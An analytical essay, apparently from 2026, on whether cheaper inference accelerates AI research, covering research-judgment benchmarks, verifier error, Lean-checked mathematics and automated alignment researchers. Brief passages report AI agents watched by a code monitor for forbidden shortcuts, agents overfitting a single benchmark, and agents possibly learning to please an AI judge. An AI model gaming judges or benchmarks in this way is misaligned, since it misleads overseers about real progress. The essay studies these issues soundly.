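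The benchmark shows how much models write in a working day, but they may need to write far more to match an expert on every task. If expert-quality work takes 5,000 times as many tokens, the same compute supports only 4,000 researchers, and leading developers already employ thousands of people. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, raise this extreme case, in which AI needs thousands of seconds of thought for each second of an expert's.

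Such researchers could also be very slow. If an AI system needed a thousand seconds of unbroken reasoning for each second of expert thought, a question that takes an expert an hour would take it six weeks, and extra chips wouldn't make the answer arrive sooner. If the system could instead spread the work over many parallel attempts, it might answer quickly but still use as many tokens.

Ord, also writing for Forethought, infers that the first human-level systems would then have less immediate effect. If these systems at first cost more than the people they could replace, safety researchers could study them and governments could see what they can do before the systems transformed society.

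Eth and Davidson reply that running costs will fall. Greenblatt and Lifland likewise expect that heavy use of inference might make the first AI researchers fewer and slower, but that their number and speed would soon rise. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers it plausible to run hundreds of thousands or even millions of artificial researchers after a few years of progress, if not at the start. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a thousandfold fall would take from about one year to just over three.

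Eth and Davidson also expect automation to speed up the fall, from efficiency doubling about every six months to perhaps every month or two. But this speedup requires a large automated workforce, which won't be available at first if automated researchers are expensive to run. Suppose they initially do only as much work as the human staff, the parallelism exponent is 0.7 and experiment compute isn't a bottleneck. If efficiency doubles every six months with the human staff alone, a thousandfold improvement takes a little over two years when r is 1.5 and about four and a half years when r is 1. Prices have usually fallen faster than this, but partly because of cheaper chips and overtraining, which can't be counted on in a software feedback loop on fixed chips.

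## Whether longer reasoning improves research judgment

Cheaper tokens make an automated researcher better only if longer thinking improves its research. Benchmark scores in mathematics and coding are weak evidence of this, because much of research consists of decisions that can't be checked against a known answer. Premise 3 is that longer thinking improves these decisions too.

### The parts of research judgment

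A researcher has to choose a question, design experiments, predict and interpret their results, and know when to stop. *TastyBench* (2025), an early attempt to measure these skills in language models, calls choosing the question "strategic taste" and pursuing it "tactical taste", which is easier to score.

Prediction is the easiest part of research judgment to score, because the model makes a forecast, someone runs the experiment, and the error is a number. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores experiment design by running whatever the model proposes and measuring how well it works. It takes less work to grade the model's plan against yes-or-no questions drawn from the paper that carried out the idea, as *Idea2Plan* (2025) does, but this can penalise a good plan that the original researchers didn't think of.

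Interpreting results and deciding when to stop an experiment are harder to isolate. Scoring a decision to abandon an experiment would require finishing it, and a misread result may cause no visible problems until several experiments later. Most of the evidence on both skills comes from people reading transcripts.

Choosing a question is the hardest part of research judgment to score, because the payoff can take years and nobody learns where the rejected questions would have led. Tests of this skill mostly rely on other people's opinions. *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly 38 papers would collect citations. The models did badly, though the researchers doubted that citation speed measures the right thing. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness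 scores. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, and compared these with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The study compared models and didn't test longer thinking. A model with better judgment than its field could also lose points on such a test if it proposed good ideas that the field hadn't yet taken up.

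### Two views of where judgment comes from

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers teaches a model to compare alternatives, look for errors and drop an approach that isn't working. On one view, these habits carry over to research decisions. A model that thinks for longer could then work out in text some things it would otherwise need an experiment to discover. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that such a model might analyse finished experiments more thoroughly, predict the results of the next ones better or come up with more hypotheses. They also think recent gains in experimental judgment may be a by-product of general improvements in models, since developers may not yet be training models for this directly.

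The other view is that judgment comes from seeing how past research decisions turned out. Research provides few informative outcomes, because a project can take a year and may fail through bad luck or a bug rather than a bad idea. Longer reasoning can reorganise what a model learned in training, but if the training didn't cover which plausible methods fail at larger scale, another 100,000 tokens may not help the model identify them. In the grade-prediction task of Gema and colleagues, for instance, a few real examples largely corrected mistakes that longer reasoning had made worse.

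In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the researchers behind it expressed doubt about whether taste learned on research with checkable results would carry over to research without them. The researcher argued that models would probably be much stronger already if training on one hard-to-check research task easily improved performance on others.

The direct way to test premise 3 is to take one trained model, change only how long it reasons, and see whether its decisions improve. Comparing an older model with a newer one can't settle the question, because the two also differ in training. Few public studies of research judgment vary how long a single model reasons.

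### Designing experiments with limited compute

In TasteVal, the model under test plans experiments but doesn't write code. It gets one of eight machine-learning problems, in areas such as selecting pre-training data or modelling human preferences, and describes each experiment to a coding agent. The coding agent, which is the same in every run, carries out the experiment on a single H100 chip and reports the results. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall. Thinking doesn't use chip time, so only the 120-hour limit restricts how long the model can think.

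The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to spend 4–16 hours reading about the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and limits, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept only the best expert attempt at each task.

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, which is the chip time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

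Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert run. The comparison is demanding because it sets the average of six model runs against the best of several human attempts. The final scores were much closer, with Opus 5.5 improving on a deliberately naive solution by only 14% more than the best expert did. Scores improve slowly late in a run, so a small advantage in score can correspond to many hours of chip time.

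The multipliers of leading models have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. This trend is across different models, so better training could explain all of it.

A separate test did vary how much one model, Claude Opus 5, thought. It ran the model at three effort settings and in a fourth setup. The fourth used max effort and also didn't let the model idle during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished.

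| Setting for Claude Opus 5 | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (best expert = 1) | Experiments cancelled per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.58 (0.39–0.93) | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Medium effort | 0.97 (0.58–1.81) | 1.07 | 0.35 |
| Max effort | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Max effort with forced thinking (six tasks only) | 2.11 (1.47–2.96) | 1.29 | 3.40 |

Going from low to max effort multiplied efficiency by 2.2. At the recent pace of improvement, new models take about three and a half months to make the same gain. The intervals for the settings overlap, but the comparison between settings is more certain than the overlap suggests, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks were in the set, and that affects every setting in a similar way.

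The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because it leaves out two tasks. On the six tasks it covers, forced thinking made the model 1.38 times as efficient as max effort alone. The interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be noise.

Jaffe and Sherburn also read the transcripts and found that, with forced thinking, Opus 5 often wrote down numerical predictions before it saw the results and listed the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. It cancelled about one in 7 experiments, compared with one in 18 at max effort and one in 70 at low effort. The higher cancellation rate coincided with better use of the chip, though cancelling more isn't always wise. The model also searched the literature much more widely, so some of the gain may have come from new information rather than longer reasoning about what it already knew.

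Whether the extra thinking was worth the money depends on what experiments cost. Based on the published costs, forced thinking added roughly $140 to a run. An improvement of 1.38 times saves about 11 of the 40 chip hours, or $28 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. On a single chip, the thinking therefore costs five times as much as it saves. If the same thinking shortened an experiment on 100 chips by the same 11 hours, it would save about $2,750. Experiments at leading developers often use far more than 100 chips, though nobody has shown that the gain carries over to that scale.

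Models still looked weaker than the best people at interpreting results. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any later single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to pack several training runs into one experiment, and rarely abandoned an idea partway through unless it found a bug.

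### Choosing between research proposals

Baig and colleagues tested models' judgment on questions without an experimental answer. The models had to predict which of two AI-written proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark contains 92 comparisons in which one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

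Researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion agreed with about 77% of these choices. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%, the best result among 19 models. The other 18 did no better than they might have by guessing.

Baig and colleagues also varied the effort settings of five models. Fable 5 rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at max effort, and from 46% to 58% in a second format, where it scored one proposal at a time. None of the other four improved in both formats.

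This is weak support for premise 3. Twelve percentage points on 92 comparisons is about 11 more correct choices, and the comparisons aren't independent because some proposals appear in up to ten of them. With five models in the experiment, one could appear to improve partly by luck. Claude Opus 5 was among the four that didn't improve consistently, although its experiments on TasteVal became more efficient with each step up in effort.

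Some of Fable 5's errors had little to do with research. Each proposal responded to a motivating question, and both the researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on how well the proposal answered it, but the models did focus on this. On the 74 comparisons between proposals for different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time, according to the online announcement of *TASTE*. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from view, models improved by 17 points on those 18. Longer reasoning would not necessarily correct such errors, because a model can keep using the wrong criterion however long it thinks.

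Readers of the announcement also pointed out that the researchers had discussed their choices and the models hadn't. One of the researchers agreed that it would be more precise to say that models did worse than pairs of people who had discussed the proposals. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Readers also objected that neither side had spent much effort. By one reader's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used very few tokens and couldn't search the web.

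### Why the two tests point in different directions

The best models beat experts on TasteVal and improve with longer thinking. On TASTE, most models do no better than chance, and only one clearly improved with longer thinking. The two tests differ in almost every respect that matters to premise 3.

| | TasteVal | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| What the model decides | Which experiment to run next | Which of two proposals is better |
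| What counts as right | The score the resulting solution achieves | The preference of an experienced researcher |
| Feedback along the way | Results of 20 or more experiments | None |
| Thinking at the highest setting | Up to 200,000 tokens or more between experiments | A few thousand tokens for each judgment |
| Human comparison | Best expert attempt at each task | Agreement among researchers after discussion |

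The most important difference between TasteVal and TASTE is probably that TasteVal gives the model feedback. A mistaken belief in TasteVal wastes one experiment, and the model can then think about why the result was disappointing, whereas in TASTE it can't correct the mistake. Longer thinking would therefore help more in TasteVal, even if it didn't improve the model's initial hunches.

Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so a model that disagrees with the researchers may have worse judgment or just different judgment. In the researchers' own arguments, Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise, and 21% to different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. An experiment could settle only the first kind of disagreement.

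To make TasteVal closer to ordinary research, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks and described the goal more vaguely. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically clear. The experts had worked with visible scores, so 0.54 is a lower bound on Opus 5's multiplier relative to experts working without them.

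Both models sensibly built their own tests. Opus 5 often used public datasets chosen to resemble the hidden one, while Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. So better models can partly make up for missing feedback. The experiment ran each model at only one effort setting, so it doesn't show whether longer thinking would help them do this.

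### Larger budgets for whole research systems

A few other studies have varied how much time or compute a single system gets, but they don't isolate judgment. *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared AI agents with human experts on seven AI research engineering tasks. When both had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high. The 2024 agents therefore benefited less from extra time than the experts did. Poor judgment is only one possible reason, because the time was spent on coding and running experiments as well as thinking.

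That weakness has since shrunk. In TasteVal, the solution improved after the 30th hour of chip time in 21% of runs by GPT-5, a 2025 model, and in 43% of runs by Fable 5.1. Jaffe and Sherburn saw no clear sign that the experts would have overtaken the models with a larger budget.

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a Google system in which several agents propose scientific hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. The ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system spent more compute. The underlying model stayed the same, so this is the right kind of test, but the ratings came from the system's own tournament. They could have risen because the hypotheses got better or because the agents got better at writing what the judging agent rated highly.

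### Predicting results without running the experiment

If a model could predict an experiment's result, nobody would need to run the experiment. Prediction is therefore the most direct way inference compute could replace *experiment compute*, the computation used to test research ideas.

Early results favoured training on known outcomes over reasoning. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from AI papers and tested whether language models could tell which had done better on benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did no better than guessing, even when it could look up related papers. A system built on GPT-4.1, which answers without a long chain of thought, was right 77% of the time after training on 6,000 pairs with known outcomes. On ideas about language processing, the trained system got 64%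 right and human experts 49%.

The study compared systems rather than thinking budgets, but it fits the view that judgment comes from seeing many outcomes. It also weakens the claim that the feedback is too sparse to learn from, because the published literature contains thousands of outcomes, more than one person could absorb. A developer can use these outcomes to train a model's judgment, which is a different method from having it think for longer.

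Jaffe and Sherburn ran a newer test with 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. A model received the description of an experiment, along with earlier experiments from the same run and their scores, and predicted the new score. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each prediction's error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that run. If scores typically changed by two points and a prediction was one point off, the result would be 0.5.

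Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because the same experiment produces somewhat different scores each time. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures. The error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and on that trend models would close 90% of the gap in late 2030.

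Compute multipliers have risen much faster than that, so better forecasts of exact scores probably explain little of the rise. Choosing a good experiment may only require knowing which of a few options is best. Jaffe and Sherburn kept each model's thinking at one setting in this test, so it is another comparison of models. Repeating it at several effort settings would take few additional resources, because the experiments have already been run.

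### Ideas that look good until someone carries them out

A research proposal can persuade reviewers and still fail when someone carries it out. In a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, expert reviewers rated AI-written research ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same group tested whether such ratings predict how the finished projects turn out. 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, written by either a person or a language model. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing which ideas were AI-written.

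The scores of the AI-written ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. This closed the earlier gap, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The study used one idea-writing system from 2024 and didn't vary its thinking budget, but it shows a risk in using longer thinking to refine untested proposals. If the model or a reviewer judges the drafts by how they read, more thinking may improve the writing more than the idea.

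Running every idea avoids this problem, but it doesn't make the ideas original. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that the AI researchers in TasteVal submitted. Most either followed an existing recipe or combined published components, some changed a component, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. A search of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs found no new components either. The experts didn't invent anything by this standard, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent a new component. The more successful runs contained more combinations and modifications, but the classification compared models and runs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time.

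*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested a broader range of professional work. It compared six models in November on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for its own employees.

An agent with mediocre judgment can still succeed if it can test enough of its ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner took this approach with agents that develop and test training methods meant to make models safer, and used 28 experienced researchers as a baseline. In such work, agents can use experiments to make many of the decisions that a person would have to make by judgment.

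## The cost of checking ideas as a limit on sampling and selection

An agent that can test its ideas needs less judgment, but its developer has to pay for the tests. Premise 4 is that someone or something can recognise good outputs at tolerable cost. A mathematician can now check many proofs cheaply by computer, but a developer may have to train a large model to find out whether a new training method works. Cheaper inference therefore helps far more in research where ideas are cheap to test.

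### Verifiers from proof checkers to AI judges

The costs in this table are only rough.

| Verifier | Cost of one check | Main way it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Computer time, usually little | The formal statement differs from the theorem people care about |
| Unit test | Seconds of computer time | The test misses a bug |
| Small experiment | A few dollars to thousands | The result is noise, or disappears at larger scale |
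| Full training run | Often millions of dollars, and months | There are too few runs to rule out luck |
| Expert opinion | Hours of a specialist's time | Experts disagree |
| AI judge | Often cents | The judge prefers ideas that read well |

(A unit test runs a piece of code on sample inputs and compares the results with the expected ones.)

Checks get more expensive from the top of the table down to the full training run. Expert opinions and AI judgments usually cost much less than a training run, but they don't test the idea. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid experienced AI safety researchers $150 an hour. AI judges cost far less, but the best one in TASTE agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time.

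When a verifier rejects a right answer, the model wastes some compute producing another. Accepting a wrong answer usually does more damage, because nobody knows to keep looking.

### Why more samples don't make up for a poor verifier

Suppose each answer is right with probability p. The verifier accepts right answers at a rate s, the true-positive rate, and wrong answers at a rate f, the false-positive rate. The probability that an accepted answer is right is then

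ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1% of answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 90 of the 100 right ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about 15% of the accepted answers are right. With 100,000 answers, it accepts ten times as many of each, and the share is still about 15%.

| Change | Share of accepted answers that are right |
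|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Ten times as many samples | 15% |
| The verifier accepts every right answer | 17% |
| The verifier accepts half as many wrong answers | 27% |
| The model is right ten times as often | 67% |
| A second, independent verifier of the same quality | 77% |

The second verifier only has to check the 585 answers that passed the first, so it can use 17 times as much compute per check without using more in total than the first. But it has to make different mistakes from the first, so running the same tests twice wouldn't help.

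Longer thinking can raise p, the probability that a single answer is good, which drawing more samples can't do. When the verifier is poor, this is a reason to use cheaper tokens for longer thinking on each answer rather than for more samples.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gave an early statement of this limit and measured it on short programming tasks. For each task, a few visible unit tests served as the verifier, and a larger hidden set determined whether a program was correct. Among programs that passed the visible tests, those written by weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. In many cases, a weaker model couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. One faulty program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed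 because the visible tests contained only whole numbers.

Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm from accepting a wrong program. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the net benefit peaked at five or fewer attempts and then fell for all four models in that comparison, even with compute treated as free.

This happens because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with a p of 50%, and half are hard, with a p of 0.1%, while s and f stay the same. With one attempt at each problem, 86% of accepted answers are right. If the model keeps trying until the verifier has accepted an answer to every problem, the share falls to 48%, because nearly all the accepted answers to hard problems are wrong.

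The models in the study are now old. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the ceiling. Stroebl and colleagues also relied on human-written tests, which a developer often won't have. But the formula applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong answers, however good the model is, so the coverage figures for repeated sampling overstate what a developer gets unless f is close to zero.

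### Choosing the best of many ideas

Research ideas usually vary in quality by degree, rather than being right or wrong. If their quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 ideas will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If a developer picks the idea with the highest score, and scores have a correlation of ρ with quality, the expected quality of the chosen idea is only ρ times as far above average. The table shows how far above average the chosen idea is expected to be, in standard deviations.

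| Number of ideas | Perfect score | Correlation of 0.7 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.70 | 1.16 |

If the scores used to select ideas have a correlation of 0.3 with the ideas' true quality, choosing among 10,000 ideas is no better than choosing among five with perfectly accurate scores. A developer who can generate ideas easily but can't reliably tell which are good therefore gains very little from generating more.

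A correlation of 0.3 means that a judge picks the better of two random ideas about 60% of the time. The best model in TASTE did about as well, but TASTE used comparisons on which a researcher had a strong preference. The correlation could be lower on closer comparisons.

Cheaper inference also allows more judgments of each idea. If ten judgments each have a correlation of 0.3 with quality and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.7. But if half of the error variance is common to all judgments, averaging any number of them can't raise the correlation above about 0.4. Copies of one model probably share many errors, so a second type of check is likely to add more than a 100th copy of the same judge.

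### When the test costs more than the idea

If an idea costs $10 in inference to generate and $10,000 in experiment compute to test, making inference ten times cheaper reduces the total from $10,010 to $10,001, or by about 0.1%. The saving depends on inference's share of the total.

| Cost of one test | Idea and test at first | With inference ten times cheaper | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $10.10 | $1.10 | 89% |
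| $10 | $20 | $11 | 45% |
| $100 | $110 | $101 | 8% |
| $10,000 | $10,010 | $10,001 | 0.1% |
| $10,000, half of it inference | $10,010 | $5,501 | 45% |

This is a serious problem for the view that cheaper inference speeds up AI research, but the 0.1% figure assumes that the developer tests every idea. Filtering ideas cheaply before testing them changes the result a lot. With a budget of $1 million, the developer could test about 100 ideas and find one 2.5 standard deviations above average. It could instead spend $100,000 on 10,000 ideas, have a model pick the 90 most promising, and test only those. Even if the model's scores correlated at only 0.3 with quality, the best of the 90 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average.

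If inference becomes ten times cheaper, the same $100,000 buys 100,000 ideas, and the winner rises to about 3.4. Without a filter, going from 3.2 to 3.4 would take roughly twice as many tests. Cheaper inference is therefore worth about as much here as doubling the test budget, which is far more than 0.1% but far less than a tenfold gain. (This assumes that the $10 includes the judge's work and that the final tests are perfect.)

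The system that Wen, Si and colleagues trained on published results picked the better of two ideas 77% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75. With a filter that accurate, the developer could find an idea about 3.8 standard deviations above average even at the old price of inference. Testing all 10,000 ideas would cost $100 million and find one only slightly better. It isn't clear that a filter trained on published ideas would do as well on new ones. Chen and colleagues propose training systems like this to predict the results of slow experiments, so that agents run only the most promising ones.

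Small experiments can also filter ideas before full tests. Suppose the result of a $100 run has a correlation of 0.7 with the result of the $10,000 test. A developer who spent half of the $1 million on small runs and the other half on full tests of the 50 most promising ideas would find an idea about 3.5 standard deviations above average. The real correlation could be lower than 0.7, because a training method that improves a small model trained for half an hour may do nothing for a large one trained for three months. A developer can measure the correlation only by running some large experiments too.

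Expensive tests also make it worthwhile to think longer about each idea. If 1% of ideas succeed, each success costs about $1 million in ideas and tests. Raising the thinking per idea from $10 to $100 adds less than 1% to the cost, so it pays for itself if the success rate rises to 1.01%. If the rate doubles, the cost of a success falls by about half. But a developer could already afford this before inference got cheaper. The benefit then depends on whether longer thinking improves the ideas at all, which is premise 3.

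Some experiments consist largely of inference. For example, a developer who compares two ways of prompting a model, or of organising a team of agents, mostly pays for tokens. Cheaper inference also makes RL experiments much cheaper, because generating attempts often takes more than half of the chip time, but it doesn't reduce the cost of pre-training experiments.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

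Mathematics comes closest to having a perfect verifier. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write out proofs in full, and the computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. (Lean itself can have bugs, and its developers fixed a serious one in 2026, but such bugs are rare.)

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts from an internal model, containing solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI mostly spread its samples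 over many problems and kept the ones that worked, which is sensible if successful samples are easy to identify.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. It estimates, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of compute. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI spent between about $1,000 and $11,000 for each problem on which it made progress. Checking the papers by hand could easily cost more than writing them, because $1,000 buys less than seven hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour.

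About 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with Lean code. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three that did not. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Lean code would have caught the error. Leech and colleagues found that 14 more manuscripts had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

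Even with Lean, someone still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A natural way to write the theorem in Lean makes it false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

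An expert can spot that mistake in two lines of code, but longer statements take more work to check. A Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, rests on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena also found that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code didn't include the paper's main theorem in the code. For Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary from the paper, not the conjecture. OpenAI hadn't said that the code covered every main theorem, but a developer who counted every paper with working code as verified would have overcounted by about 15%.

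Running the checker on very large proofs can take a lot of computing power and memory. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained 13 million lines of Lean, and an ordinary computer ran out of memory checking it. The check needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. This is still far less work than having people read the whole proof.

Translating a proof into Lean used to be the largest cost of checking it, and cheaper inference directly lowers that cost. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten new results that took about $2,000 of tokens in total to find. The model that found them then translated each argument into Lean.

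Six months earlier, OpenAI had relied much more on human readers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, of which at least five were probably correct. OpenAI initially believed another attempt was correct but later concluded it was wrong. In mathematics, cheaper inference now makes it cheaper both to find proofs and to check them, so premise 4 holds better there than in almost any other field.

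### Programs that a computer can score

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, applies the same approach to problems whose solutions are programs. The user supplies a description of the goal, a simple first program and an *evaluator*, code that runs a program and scores it. In the search that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes, a language model changes some of the best programs so far, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones go into the next round.

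According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), the system has improved data-centre scheduling, circuit design and the code that multiplies matrices on AI chips. The matrix code matters most for the software feedback loop. A developer can check in seconds or minutes whether new code gives the right results and runs faster. Some research on runtime efficiency is therefore quick to verify, and its results make the next round of inference cheaper.

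A good evaluator can take a long time to write, even if running it takes little compute. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered a missing constraint only after seeing the results of a run. Part of the work of judging ideas had moved to the start of the research, but people still had to do it. This work is small per idea when the developer runs thousands of searches on the same problem, but it may be most of the work of judging ideas when a question is asked only once.

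Generating candidates seems to be the easier part to reproduce. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system like AlphaEvolve that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The paper's experiments also show that openly available models can compete at lower cost.

### Automated researchers with a benchmark to improve

Most AI research has no proof checker, but some of it has benchmarks that people already accept as reasonable measures. Chen and colleagues gave this kind of problem to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to develop training methods that would make a small open model less prone to one of ten failures, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) or making up claims.

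Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each round went as follows:

1. An agent read the other agents' results and searched the literature.
2. It chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
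5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and checked that it hadn't lost general ability.

The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on the benchmarks. This is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't score well by making large gains on just one. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to other tests of the same failure.

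The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for the same benchmarks. On the seven failures for which people proposed methods, the agents passed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the agents could learn from their results, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. It therefore shows the value of easy testing more clearly than it shows who has better ideas.

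Thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. A good starting point seems to matter less when agents can test an idea in half an hour, because they can quickly drop a bad one.

The costs here are almost the reverse of the earlier example. An agent used about $4 of inference an hour, so five agents would use $960 over a full 48 hours. If they tested 150 methods in that time, each method would take $6.40 of inference and, at $3 per chip-hour, $1.50 of training. Making inference ten times cheaper would then cut the total by almost three quarters. (This leaves out the cost of running the benchmarks, some of which is also inference.)

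Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to take more time and compute to study. Some may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, so each test would take many long runs instead of 30 minutes. They also say the approach needs an existing benchmark, so the agents cannot work on a failure that nobody has noticed yet.

In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a much larger model than the ones in the main study. The test used simulated conversations in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Each test was short because the agent could only create training data, not change the training method. Since the test consisted largely of inference, even research on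 a leading model can take fairly little compute to check when the change is small and the behaviour shows up in conversation.

### When the experiment is the verifier

Proposals that read well often fail in practice, as *The Ideation-Execution Gap* showed when researchers carried out AI-written ideas. Members of the same group have since built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs it and returns the score, described in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026). They used it to look for ways to train a very small language model as quickly as possible and to improve the RL training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

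On the first problem, each idea got 25 minutes on eight chips. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that is about $8 per idea, or $6,700 for the 800 ideas in a full search. In the second round of this evolutionary search, half of the ideas combined earlier ones that had beaten the baseline, and the other half were new. Later rounds gradually shifted towards combinations.

| Problem | Baseline | Best AI result | Best human result |
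|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after RL training | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train the small model | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human results aren't quite comparable with each other, because the RL figure comes from students on a university course and the training time comes from a long-running public competition. In the RL problem, the winning AI result came mostly from careful tuning of settings.

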